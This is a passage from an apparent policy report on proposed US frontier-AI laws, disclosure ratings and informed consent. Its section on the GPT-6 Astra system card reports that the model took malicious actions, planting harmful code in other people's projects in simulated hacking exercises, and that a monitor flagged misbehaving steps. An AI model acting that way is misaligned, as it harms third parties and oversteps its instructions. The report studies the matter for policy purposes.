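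In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours (*Congress moves at tech pace*, LessWrong). It would override state rules only on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, but it has no expiry date. The bill would displace statutes such as SB 53, RAISE and an Illinois law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. It was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (*US HB9925*, LegiScan), and Congress had not passed it by early December.

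The heaviest duties would fall on developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough that its model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

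The verifier would see unredacted records and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings before officials read them. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its planned fixes, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether they were adequate. A redacted version of the report would go to the public within 30 days.

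A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but could not itself block the model. This limit is sensible because the developer would choose its own verifier, and voters cannot remove a private firm that makes bad decisions.

The same choice could make verifiers too lenient, because developers might prefer the least demanding one. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, argues that competition will improve verifiers' methods. To prevent leniency, the bill requires the Under Secretary to approve each verifier's methods, and to revoke its licence if the models it checked turn out to be inadequately protected. A verifier could keep its licence if it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

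That threat is credible only if someone checks the verifiers' work before a disaster. The Under Secretary could order a second assessment at any time, but the bill doesn't require routine ones. It also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except when wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. A careless verifier could therefore stay in business for years. Anthropic proposed a better remedy for lenient testing in June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Its system would rate evaluators and assign them to developers. Evaluators have less reason to please a developer that doesn't choose them.

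### Emergency orders from the Commerce Department

The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary of Commerce the power to block a model. The Secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary judgement that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there was no time. The order would have to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting it, and it would lapse within 45 days.

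To continue the block, the Secretary would need to issue a final order with written findings. The order could last up to 90 days, and each renewal would require new findings based on the current facts. Without a renewal, the initial block and the final order could together last up to 135 days. An order could cover a model's development and use inside the company as well as its release, and disobeying one could cost $10 million a day.

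A developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide it. The department would have to show that "adequate evidence supports the order". But the Secretary could appoint the hearing officer, so the person who imposed the block would largely control its first review.

Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, no court would examine the evidence behind it. A company could lose its main product for six weeks on weak evidence and have no ordinary way to prove that the evidence was weak.

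Had the bill been in force during the nineteen-day shutdown of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic would have learned the grounds for the order and what it had to do to end it. Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days. But the shutdown could still have ended before any judge considered it. The public would have seen an explanation when the Secretary lifted the order, but not the order itself, because the bill requires publication only of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift a block.

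The bill's trigger might have prevented the shutdown. Amazon's jailbreak seems unlikely to have threatened 50 lives or $1 billion of property, since much weaker models could write the same exploit. However, the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. A Secretary could argue that any model able to help a terrorist presents such a risk today. Congress should settle what "imminent" means before it passes the bill, because a pre-release evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous ability but rarely that someone is about to use it.

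The bill also limits a developer's ability to defend its model by pointing to a rival's. It disregards harmful information that people can find elsewhere, but the other source can't be a large general-purpose AI model. Two developers with equally dangerous models therefore couldn't each claim the exception by citing the other's model. Another clause covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", so a developer might still try this argument when a similar model is free to download.

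The bill creates a specialist regulator, but the Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary and could issue an order over the Under Secretary's objection. Someone has to be accountable for such a serious decision, and a cabinet secretary is a reasonable choice. But after the events of June, the Secretary should at least have to publish the specialist's advice and explain any decision to reject it.

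### Making the government prove its case first

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, goes to the other extreme. To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophic harm, using the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. Stanciuc (2026) summarises these terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

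According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the department would need to build its own case, separate from the outside evaluator's findings, and the court would decide every question without deferring to either of them. This would protect developers well against a political grudge, but it would be slow in an emergency unless the court granted a temporary order while it considered the case. Also, few judges have the expertise to choose between rival accounts of a biological test.

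The standard of proof could also cause a problem, because civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. A court that asked whether a model was probably dangerous would refuse to block one with a 32% chance of being dangerous, even if wrongly releasing it would do ten times as much harm as wrongly blocking it. The law should make clear that the department has to prove the size of the risk, not that harm is likely.

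Under the draft, the court would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, complained that the court wouldn't also have to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. This may matter less than he fears, since the department would already have shown a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. His stronger criticism, as Hashim reports it, is that the draft would stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so it might make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now.

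The outside evaluators in Anthropic's draft would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. But the draft would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or safe models, so any stricter standard would need another act of Congress.

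Anthropic's position had changed a great deal since June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), published on June 10, reported that Amodei argued for blocking or reversing releases that fail safety standards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compared Anthropic's proposal to aircraft testing and contrasted it with an OpenAI proposal from the previous week that would not let an evaluator block a release. Two days after Amodei's essay, the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline without publishing any evidence.

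Hashim thinks this experience made Anthropic more concerned with protecting itself than with giving the government enough power. That is plausible, and the company's interests are a good reason to be suspicious of the draft. But the worry about misuse of that power could still be right, because an administration could use it against any developer it had a grievance with. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

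### Shutdown orders, longer testing and speed limits

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that may fall between the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft. It would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026) reported these terms in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, when the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

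A separate House bill from July, by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers of the most powerful models to build in a "kill switch" for emergencies such as a loss of control. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit its model. Ignoring an order could cost $20 million a day, ten times the penalty for having no switch. Much would depend on rules that the department's cybersecurity agency has yet to write, defining which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

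A working switch could have helped during July's break-in at Hugging Face, but it would be no use for an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

Another bill would create an AI Safety Board and provide 45 days of access to a model. That is more than twice as long as METR had with GPT-5, but more testing time doesn't determine who should act on the result.

Amodei's November plan would extend the government's power to cover model training. It has five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a power to slow or block risky training. He rejects a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states would carry on and that developers can build AI safely.

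The proposed speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days and delayed part of the training of its next model by at least six weeks. The difference between 14 days and 60 is a good argument for a law, because a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, while a legal limit would delay every American developer equally.

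Unlike limits on customers, a wait before internal use would also give testers time to examine a model before it starts to shape its successor. But a fixed period treats every much stronger model alike, whatever its test results. It would be easier to justify if a developer could end the wait early by showing that the model was safe. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan has had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

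### Rules for choosing partners and checking the testers

Any of these powers could include giving a model to only some organisations. Under the June executive order, the government and the developer choose trusted partners without published criteria. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the standards agency NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

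Under such criteria, a company might qualify because it maintains software that many hospitals use or runs a regional power grid. A small software maker could show that it met the same test as a large bank. The criteria would also have to cover security, since an organisation that can't protect a model from theft shouldn't receive it. Publishing the criteria would reveal very little to an attacker, because they would describe the partners and not the model's abilities that worry the government.

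The Federation also objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for dangerous hacking ability and decides which models meet it. If the standard is wrong, the same official is unlikely to notice. The Federation suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models against the standard, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money.

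However, they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency. A research centre could catch a technical mistake, but it might be reluctant to contradict its main customer about a company that the Pentagon had publicly attacked. A developer should therefore also be able to ask for a second assessment from a body funded by another department or a university.

The remaining safeguards are written reasons, deadlines and outside review. Written reasons let the developer fix the problem or show that the evidence is wrong. A deadline stops officials from prolonging a block by doing nothing. Review by someone outside the department encourages officials to check their evidence before they act. The FRONTIER Act has good rules on reasons and deadlines. Its main weakness is late review, which Congress could fix by letting a judge examine a provisional order after, say,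 14 days. The block could stay in force during the review, so the public would remain protected.

### Favouritism, capture, delay and China

The secret clearing of partners and the court ruling against the Pentagon make favouritism a serious objection. A statute would help by giving companies rules they could enforce. The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue if officials used another.

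Officials could still give a different reason, such as foreign access to technology, or make an informal request that a nervous company accepts. The bill also allows an order to apply to "particular persons or categories of persons" but sets no criteria for choosing them. Unless Congress adds published criteria, the bill could reproduce the trusted-partner system under a better legal process.

Large companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. Trump adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Established developers can afford audits and legal fees that would ruin a small competitor. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this by requiring licensed verifiers only for the very largest companies. Because of its revenue tests, however, a laboratory that had spent $3 billion on AI but had nothing to sell would not have to publish a safety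 framework, although the Secretary could still block its models. Congress could drop the revenue tests and base the duty on spending and a model's abilities.

Delay harms defenders and ordinary users as well as developers. An open-ended review is the worst kind of delay, because officials get blamed if they approve a dangerous model but rarely if they hold back a useful one. If a block ends automatically, officials have to justify extending it, but an order might also lapse because the department was short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that most of what such a regime would need, including organisations able to assess models, doesn't exist yet. Congress would have to pay for enough testers to meet its deadlines.

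The objection about China is strongest against long restrictions. A 135-day block would have used up nine-tenths of Claude Mythos 5's five-month lead over open-weight models in hacking, while a two-week block would have used up less than a tenth.

Blocking a public release doesn't stop a developer from improving its model or giving it to defenders, so it slows American technical progress less than the objection suggests. Blocking training or internal use is more likely to let a foreign rival catch up. The government should therefore need stronger evidence to stop research than to delay a release, unless the danger comes from the research itself, as it did at Hugging Face. Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China over safety while keeping its export controls on technology. If those talks fail, it would be much harder to defend limiting American training for more than a few months.

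## Do people and organisations act on published risk ratings?

Most people ignore most of the risk information they receive. They are more likely to act on a simple rating if they see it when making a choice and have a realistic alternative. Organisations pay closer attention to their own ratings, but they can sometimes improve a score without making anyone safer. Published evaluation results are therefore more likely to influence AI developers and expert buyers than ordinary users.

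### Better choices or better products

Customers who see a low hygiene grade in a restaurant window may eat elsewhere, which protects only those who notice the grade. The owner may also clean the kitchen for fear of losing customers, which protects everyone who eats there.

The difference matters for AI because bystanders can't protect themselves by choosing a different model. A bank that reads about a weakness and buys another model mainly protects itself and its customers, but if the developer fixes the weakness because it expects bad publicity, it may also protect a hospital that has never used the model.

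*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) studied 18 disclosure policies and described how they work as a cycle. An organisation publishes information, people change their choices, and the organisation notices and responds. The cycle can fail at any step. It can also change behaviour without helping. For example, shoppers who read nutrition labels might choose biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, or eat so many of the healthier biscuits that they gain nothing.

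Organisations sometimes respond to a disclosure rule before anyone reads what they disclose. When US law required chief executives to sign their companies' reports on toxic pollution, some said they had looked closely at their company's total for the first time. Requiring an AI company's chief executive to sign each system card might have a similar effect, even if few customers read the card.

### When information enters a decision

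According to Fung and colleagues, people use information when it helps them achieve something they want, fits the way they already make decisions, and is easy to understand. Restaurant grades meet all three conditions. Customers want to avoid food poisoning, see the grade at the door, and know from school what an A means.

US employers have had to tell workers about hazardous chemicals since 1983, but one study found that workers understood only about 60% of the information on the safety sheets. Even a worker who understood every word might be unable to change jobs or persuade the employer to use a different chemical. Notices of factory closures are much easier to understand, but they arrive only 60 days before the closure, usually too late to change the decision. The colour-coded terrorism warnings that the US government introduced in 2002 were also simple, but they gave people little idea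 what to do.

Of the eight policies that Fung and colleagues examined most closely, only restaurant grades and company financial reports had become a regular part of decisions both for the people using the information and for the organisations disclosing it. Financial reports are hard to read, but brokers and analysts interpret them for investors. Managers then watch the share price, which affects the cost of raising money and often their own pay.

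US banks must report their mortgage lending by race, income and neighbourhood. Few borrowers look at the figures, but community groups used them to expose discrimination and put pressure on banks. Banks took this pressure most seriously when they wanted to merge, because regulators would then examine their lending record.

A system card of more than 300 pages is more like a financial report than a restaurant grade. A bank choosing a model for thousands of employees has good reason to pay someone to read it, but a teenager who picks a chatbot because friends use it does not. An employee may be in the same position as the factory worker, because the employer has already chosen the model.

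A single grade would be easier to use, but it would hide disagreements about what matters. Almost everyone wants a restaurant kitchen to be clean, but users want different things from an AI model. A hospital may want one that reads handwriting reliably, while a novelist may care more about how often it refuses to write a violent scene. Anyone giving the model an overall grade would have to decide how much weight each of these deserves.

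### The case against mandatory disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue that better design will not fix the standard notices required by law, such as the loan forms or lists of surgical risks that businesses and professionals must give to people with less expertise. They do accept that information can help people decide.

Such a notice works only if lawmakers ask for the right information, the business supplies it properly, and the recipient reads, understands and uses it. If each of those five steps had a hypothetical 70% chance of success, the notice would work in only 17% of cases. A policy can therefore fail even when each step usually goes well.

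The Regulatory Review's *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), an essay by the same two professors, adds that people receive notices that are too numerous as well as too long. The US consumer finance agency designed a clearer mortgage form, which did well in experiments. But a borrower at a real closing receives at least 50 forms, often more than a hundred pages in total. Each agency can improve its own form, but none has the authority to reduce the total.

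AI notices could pile up in the same way. A firm that uses ten models, each with a card revised monthly, would receive 120 cards a year.

*The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2020) showed how little people read when they want to get past a notice. The study asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and students spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms of service. Under those terms, users agreed to give up their first-born child as payment and to let the company share their data with employers and the National Security Agency. About 98% of the students missed these clauses.

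The students had little at stake, so a hospital signing an expensive contract would probably read more than they did. But the experiment is a good guide to how people behave when they must accept a long AI notice before asking a question.

Even a short, well-placed notice may have only a small effect. A Cochrane review of calorie labels by Clarke and colleagues (2025) found that the labels reduced the energy in the food people chose by about 1.8%, or 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal. People see the label as they choose, and most know roughly what a calorie is, but many still want the higher-calorie food. A small average change across millions of meals may still be worthwhile because the labels are cheap.

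Ben-Shahar and Schneider make a strong case against expecting ordinary users to read system cards, but a weaker one against publishing them. *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, a reply to their work, argues that a disclosure should be judged against its aim. Wide readership matters if the aim is to help each buyer choose, but a few readers may be enough to improve products over time, provided the seller cares what they think.

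The two professors also argue that people do better with expert intermediaries, who digest complex information for others, and that these experts don't need disclosure laws. The second claim is doubtful for AI, because an outside expert can test a public model but can't see its unfiltered abilities or the results of private tests unless the developer grants access or publishes them.

Their warning that disclosure can displace better regulation is more serious. Lawmakers like disclosure because it is cheap and companies prefer it to stricter rules. Lawmakers who require developers to publish their test results may feel that they have dealt with the risk, even if nobody has the power to act on an alarming result.

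### What happened in Los Angeles restaurants

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display a grade from their latest hygiene inspection, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results.

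Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied 13,544 restaurants in Los Angeles County from 1996 to 1998, the year the county introduced hygiene grades. Some cities made the grades compulsory later than others, which helped them estimate the grades' effect. The grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before 1998, a restaurant's score made no difference to its revenue, but afterwards a restaurant earned about 5% more with an A than with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

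The fall in admissions was important because inspectors might have become more generous once a low grade could ruin a business, which would have raised scores without making any kitchen cleaner. If fewer people were getting ill, the improvement was probably real. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant grades, and many of the public debates about them cited this finding.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found a serious problem with the Los Angeles result. While planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, they noticed that hospital admissions vary so much that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect. To find out why the Los Angeles result had looked so clear, they extended the hospital records from 5 years to 26 and added reports of illnesses that had not led to a hospital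 stay.

Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history a few years before the grades appeared. The main source seems to have been a single large egg ranch. Cases were already falling by 1998, including in counties that had not changed their policy on grades.

Jin and Leslie's method compares the change in Los Angeles with the change elsewhere. This works only if both places would have followed the same trend without the grades. Between 1997 and 1998, reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people fell from 20.0 to 16.1 in Los Angeles County. In Orange County next door, which did not grade restaurants, they fell from 20.3 to 12.0. The difference between the two changes is:

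(16.1 − 20.0) − (12.0 − 20.3) = +4.4

Los Angeles therefore did worse than its neighbour by 4.4 cases per 100,000. The outbreak may have faded faster in Orange County, so this doesn't mean that the grades made people ill, but it shows how much the result depends on the comparison.

Ho and colleagues also applied the original model to the other Southern California counties, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. The estimated fall in admissions was about a quarter, much the same as in Los Angeles. When they used the same counties as the comparison group and corrected an assumption about illness trends, the effect of the grades disappeared.

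Jin and Leslie (2019) replied and stood by their conclusion. They acknowledged that the fall in Los Angeles was not significantly different from the fall in the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties as well. That could explain part of the fall in 1998, but not why cases in Orange County began to fall in 1996, two years before Los Angeles had grades.

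The 20% figure is therefore not reliable evidence that grades prevent illness. Grades may still prevent some illness. Ho and colleagues found that better methods could miss even a substantial effect in these data. Without the hospital result, the higher inspection scores are also harder to interpret. The Transparency Policy Project, the research group behind *Full Disclosure*, reports some evidence that Los Angeles inspectors became more lenient over time. It also cites research finding grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

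The evidence that customers respond to grades is stronger. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the revenue finding, and *Digitizing Disclosure* found a similar response in San Francisco. When the review site Yelp posted hygiene scores, purchase intentions fell by 12% at low-scoring restaurants relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second alert.

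A body that grades AI models would face the same pressure as the inspectors. A developer that loses customers because of a low grade has a reason to lobby for easier tests, so someone should occasionally check the grades against what happens in real use.

### Surgeons who avoided sicker patients

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, and it added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both kinds of rate in November 1992. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons would not look worse for taking difficult cases. Several early studies concluded that care in New York had improved dramatically.

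Those studies included only patients who had the operation. A surgeon may know things about a patient that the risk adjustment misses, and can improve the published figure by turning away the riskiest patients.

Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients. Eighty are fairly healthy, and each has a 2.5% chance of dying after surgery. The other 20 are very ill, with a 10% chance of dying if they have the operation and a 20% chance if they don't. If the surgeon operates on all 100, about 4 die, and the published death rate is 4%. If the surgeon turns the very ill patients away, the published rate falls to 2.5%, but total deaths rise to about 6, because about 4 of the very ill patients die instead of 2.

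Dranove, Kessler and colleagues looked for this behaviour in Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 (*Is More Information Better?*, 2003). They compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states, both for elderly bypass patients and for all elderly heart attack patients. Hospitals have little chance to choose heart attack patients, because heart attacks are emergencies.

After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were healthier before their operations. Their earlier hospital use, a rough measure of illness, fell by 3.7% to 5.3% relative to other states. Heart attack patients showed no such fall, which suggests that surgeons had become more selective. In a separate survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

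Sicker heart attack patients did worse as a result. Their rate of returning to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Healthier patients had more bypass operations and benefited slightly, while hospital spending rose for both groups. The report cards helped some very ill patients reach teaching hospitals, but Dranove and colleagues concluded that the overall effect was harmful, at least in the short run. Their data cover only elderly patients and the first few years of the report cards, and surgeons may have improved later.

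An AI developer could do something similar by making its model refuse difficult medical questions. The model would give fewer harmful answers and get a better safety score, but a person with no doctor to ask would get no help. A rating should therefore count both the harmful answers a model gives and the useful answers it wrongly withholds.

### How AI ratings are built

Four well-known AI ratings measure quite different things:

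| Rating | What it examines | How it reaches a result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons | A model's replies to prompts about 12 kinds of hazard | Software counts unsafe replies and compares them with a reference system | How the model behaves when it works unattended |
| Common Sense Media's AI risk ratings | Products that children and teenagers use | Reviewers test the product and assign a level of risk | Most risks to people who don't use the product |
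| AI Safety Index, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute | Developers' safety practices | A panel of experts gives letter grades | Whether a model suits a particular job |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, from university researchers | What developers disclose | Researchers score 100 yes-or-no indicators | Whether the model is safe |

When results are presented as grades or numbers, it is easy to miss that they measure different things. A developer could score well for transparency by describing a dangerous model in full. A company with a mediocre safety grade might still sell the best model for reading scanned forms.

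A grade can also cover a wide range. In the first version of AILuminate, released in December 2024, a model counted as "Good" if it gave between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unsafe replies as the reference system, so one "Good" model could give three times as many as another.

Common Sense Media comes closest to meeting the conditions that Fung and colleagues describe. It rates the product a child would use, and a parent can often choose a different one. In 2025, it rated the versions of Google's Gemini for under-13s and teenagers as high risk. A parent can act on that rating more easily than on a grade for Google as a company, unless the child's school has already chosen Gemini.

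The Transparency Index offers some evidence that developers respond to ratings. Their average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, partly because the researchers had begun asking companies for information directly. The average was 40 in December 2025, but the researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, so the fall doesn't show how much any one developer's openness declined. The earlier rise shows that developers will disclose more when someone asks and publishes the answers, but not that they made their models safer.

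### A short card against a full report

In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues tested whether a shorter document helps people use information about an AI system. They recruited 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public. Each person read about two imaginary supermarket systems, one that recognised customers' faces at the checkout and one that read number plates in the car park. A one-page card described one system, and a full report described the other. After reading each document, participants wrote an email supporting or opposing the system it described.

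Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used:

| Group | Score with report | Score with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

The card was clearly better for this task. Members of the public wrote better emails with the card than either group of professionals did with the report. But some participants, including experts, thought the card left out too much for a complex decision.

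The scoring may have favoured the card, because emails scored highly for giving specific arguments about risks, benefits, data and safeguards, and the card set these out under separate headings. A writer could score well by taking a point from each section without judging which mattered most.

The experiment also required people to read the document and did not involve a purchase. The redesigned mortgage form did well under similar conditions before it was used at real closings, where it is one of many documents. A more demanding test would give purchasing staff a real choice between two models, vary the information they receive, and record which model they buy and how often it later causes problems.

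### Shortening the Astra system card

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra contains a result that matters to any software firm planning to let the model work on its own. A short notice based on it might read:

> GPT-6 Astra: notice for software firms, September 2026
>
> In simulated hacking exercises, Astra took malicious actions, such as planting harmful code in other people's projects, in 12 of every 100 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access. It did so in fewer than 1 in 100 when they more clearly ruled it out. We recommend that firms state any limits explicitly, block access the model does not need, and have a person check its code before using it.

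A manager could read this notice in half a minute and know what to do. But it omits AISI's open question of whether Astra attacked only targets it believed were fake, and it leaves out the size of the test. The second figure comes from 2 of 500 runs, so the true rate could easily be as high as 1.4%. "2 of 500" would therefore be better than "fewer than 1 in 100", which is too strong a claim.

The choice of result matters even more. In OpenAI's replay of past coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's 54,218 steps as serious misbehaviour, or about 6 in 10,000. The 12% in the notice is nearly 200 times as high. OpenAI would presumably want the notice to give the lower figure, and a competitor the higher one.

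The two figures also count different things. The 12% is for a whole run, while the lower figure is for a single step. If an agent took 200 steps, each with the same independent risk, its chance of at least one serious misbehaviour would be:

1 − (1 − 34/54,218)²⁰⁰ ≈ 12%

The match with the hacking exercises is a coincidence, since the tasks and the misbehaviour differed. But a firm that saw only "6 in 10,000" could badly underestimate the risk of leaving Astra to work all night.

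A second paragraph could explain all this, and an engineer choosing a model for the firm should have it. A programmer who just wants to start work would probably skip it. The firm or OpenAI could make the most important advice a default setting for that programmer, keeping internet access off until someone has a reason to turn it on.

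## What would informed consent to using an AI system require?

To give informed consent to using an AI system, a person must be able to weigh the decision, understand the main risks and alternatives, be free to refuse, and knowingly permit a particular use. An adult choosing a chatbot can often meet these conditions for risks to herself. An employee whose manager requires her to use an AI agent usually can't. A patient can meet them for only some medical uses of AI. In medical research, where many consent rules began, a committee must also approve the study before researchers may ask anyone to join.

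### The elements of consent

*The Nuremberg Code* (1949) lists ten conditions for experiments on people, set out by the judges who tried Nazi doctors after the Second World War. The first makes voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The subject must have the legal capacity to consent, be free from force, deceit and pressure, and know enough about the experiment and its hazards to make a real decision. Whoever runs the experiment is personally responsible for the quality of the consent and can't delegate that duty.

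The Belmont Report (1979), which a US national commission wrote to guide research on people, divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Researchers must make sure that people understand, and try harder when the risks are more serious. The report also distinguishes coercion, which involves a threat, from undue influence, such as an excessive reward. Offering a student with no money a very large fee to join a dangerous study could be undue influence even if nobody threatened her.

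Faden and Beauchamp's *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (1986) lists the five elements that appear most often in the literature: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent. The two ethicists think this list overemphasises disclosure. A surgeon who needs an operation may already know all the risks, so she can give informed consent without disclosure. They define consent as an authorisation by someone who substantially understands the proposal and acts substantially free of other people's control.

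Authorising something is more than going along with it. Faden and Beauchamp compare a patient who merely submits to a doctor's orders with a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal, and neither has given permission. A person who authorises a plan takes on some responsibility for the result and has to understand that she is doing so. A user who clicks past a clause making her liable for an AI agent's mistakes hasn't understood that she is taking on this responsibility.

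### Three standards for disclosure

In the early 1970s, most American courts that had considered what doctors must tell patients required only what doctors customarily disclosed. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected this standard in *Canterbury v Spence* (1972), the case of a 19-year-old clerk whose surgeon had not warned him of a roughly 1% risk of paralysis. The judges doubted that doctors had any real custom about what to disclose, and worried that a habit of saying nothing could pass for one. They also thought that the patient should decide whether to accept a risk, so the profession should not control the information he needed to decide.

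The court instead required doctors to disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant. It did not require them to disclose everything the individual patient would have wanted to know, because a doctor can't guess each patient's concerns. Doctors also don't have to mention every remote risk, or dangers most people already know about, such as infection after surgery.

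In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court added a duty that doctors owe to the particular patient. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor didn't mention this because she thought most women would then ask for a caesarean, which she believed was against their interests. The delivery went wrong, and the baby had serious disabilities, according to the court's press summary.

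The lower courts had concentrated on the risk of a grave injury to the baby, which was small. The Supreme Court pointed out that an obstructed birth was an emergency that could badly injure the mother, so her doctor should have told her about the 9% to 10% risk of one and the alternative of a caesarean. Under the court's test, a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would find it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would. No fixed percentage can determine whether a risk is significant, and a doctor cannot meet the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or getting a signature on a form.

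Suppose a hospital uses a model that misreads one in 200 handwritten notes, and a patient's only record of a serious drug allergy is handwritten. The standards would treat her differently:

- **What doctors customarily tell:** if doctors don't usually mention the hospital's software, her doctor can say nothing.
- **What a reasonable patient would want:** her doctor should probably tell her if nobody checks the model's reading before prescribing.
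- **What matters to this patient:** her doctor must warn her if he knows or should know about the allergy, even if most patients wouldn't care about the error rate.

AI developers mostly follow something like the customary standard, since they decide much of what goes into a system card. A reasonable-user standard would be better for companies that never meet their users. The *Montgomery* standard suits hospitals better, but a chatbot company could sometimes meet it. For example, the company can design its chatbot to give a specific warning when a user mentions that she is pregnant and asks about a medicine. The duty should cover only what the user brings up in that conversation, because a broader duty would give companies a reason to search users' private messages.

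The Supreme Court also rejected the idea that patients must ask about risks, because patients who know the least about the risks are the least able to ask about them. By the same reasoning, a link to a system card is not enough when the user doesn't know that the card describes a danger to her.

Requiring more disclosure has drawbacks. Doctors have little time, some patients would rather trust their doctors, and the *Montgomery* test makes lawsuits harder to predict. The court accepted some unpredictability to protect patients, and it allowed patients to decline the information. It also let doctors withhold a risk if telling the patient would seriously damage her health, but not to prevent her from making a choice they consider wrong.

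### How much do research participants understand?

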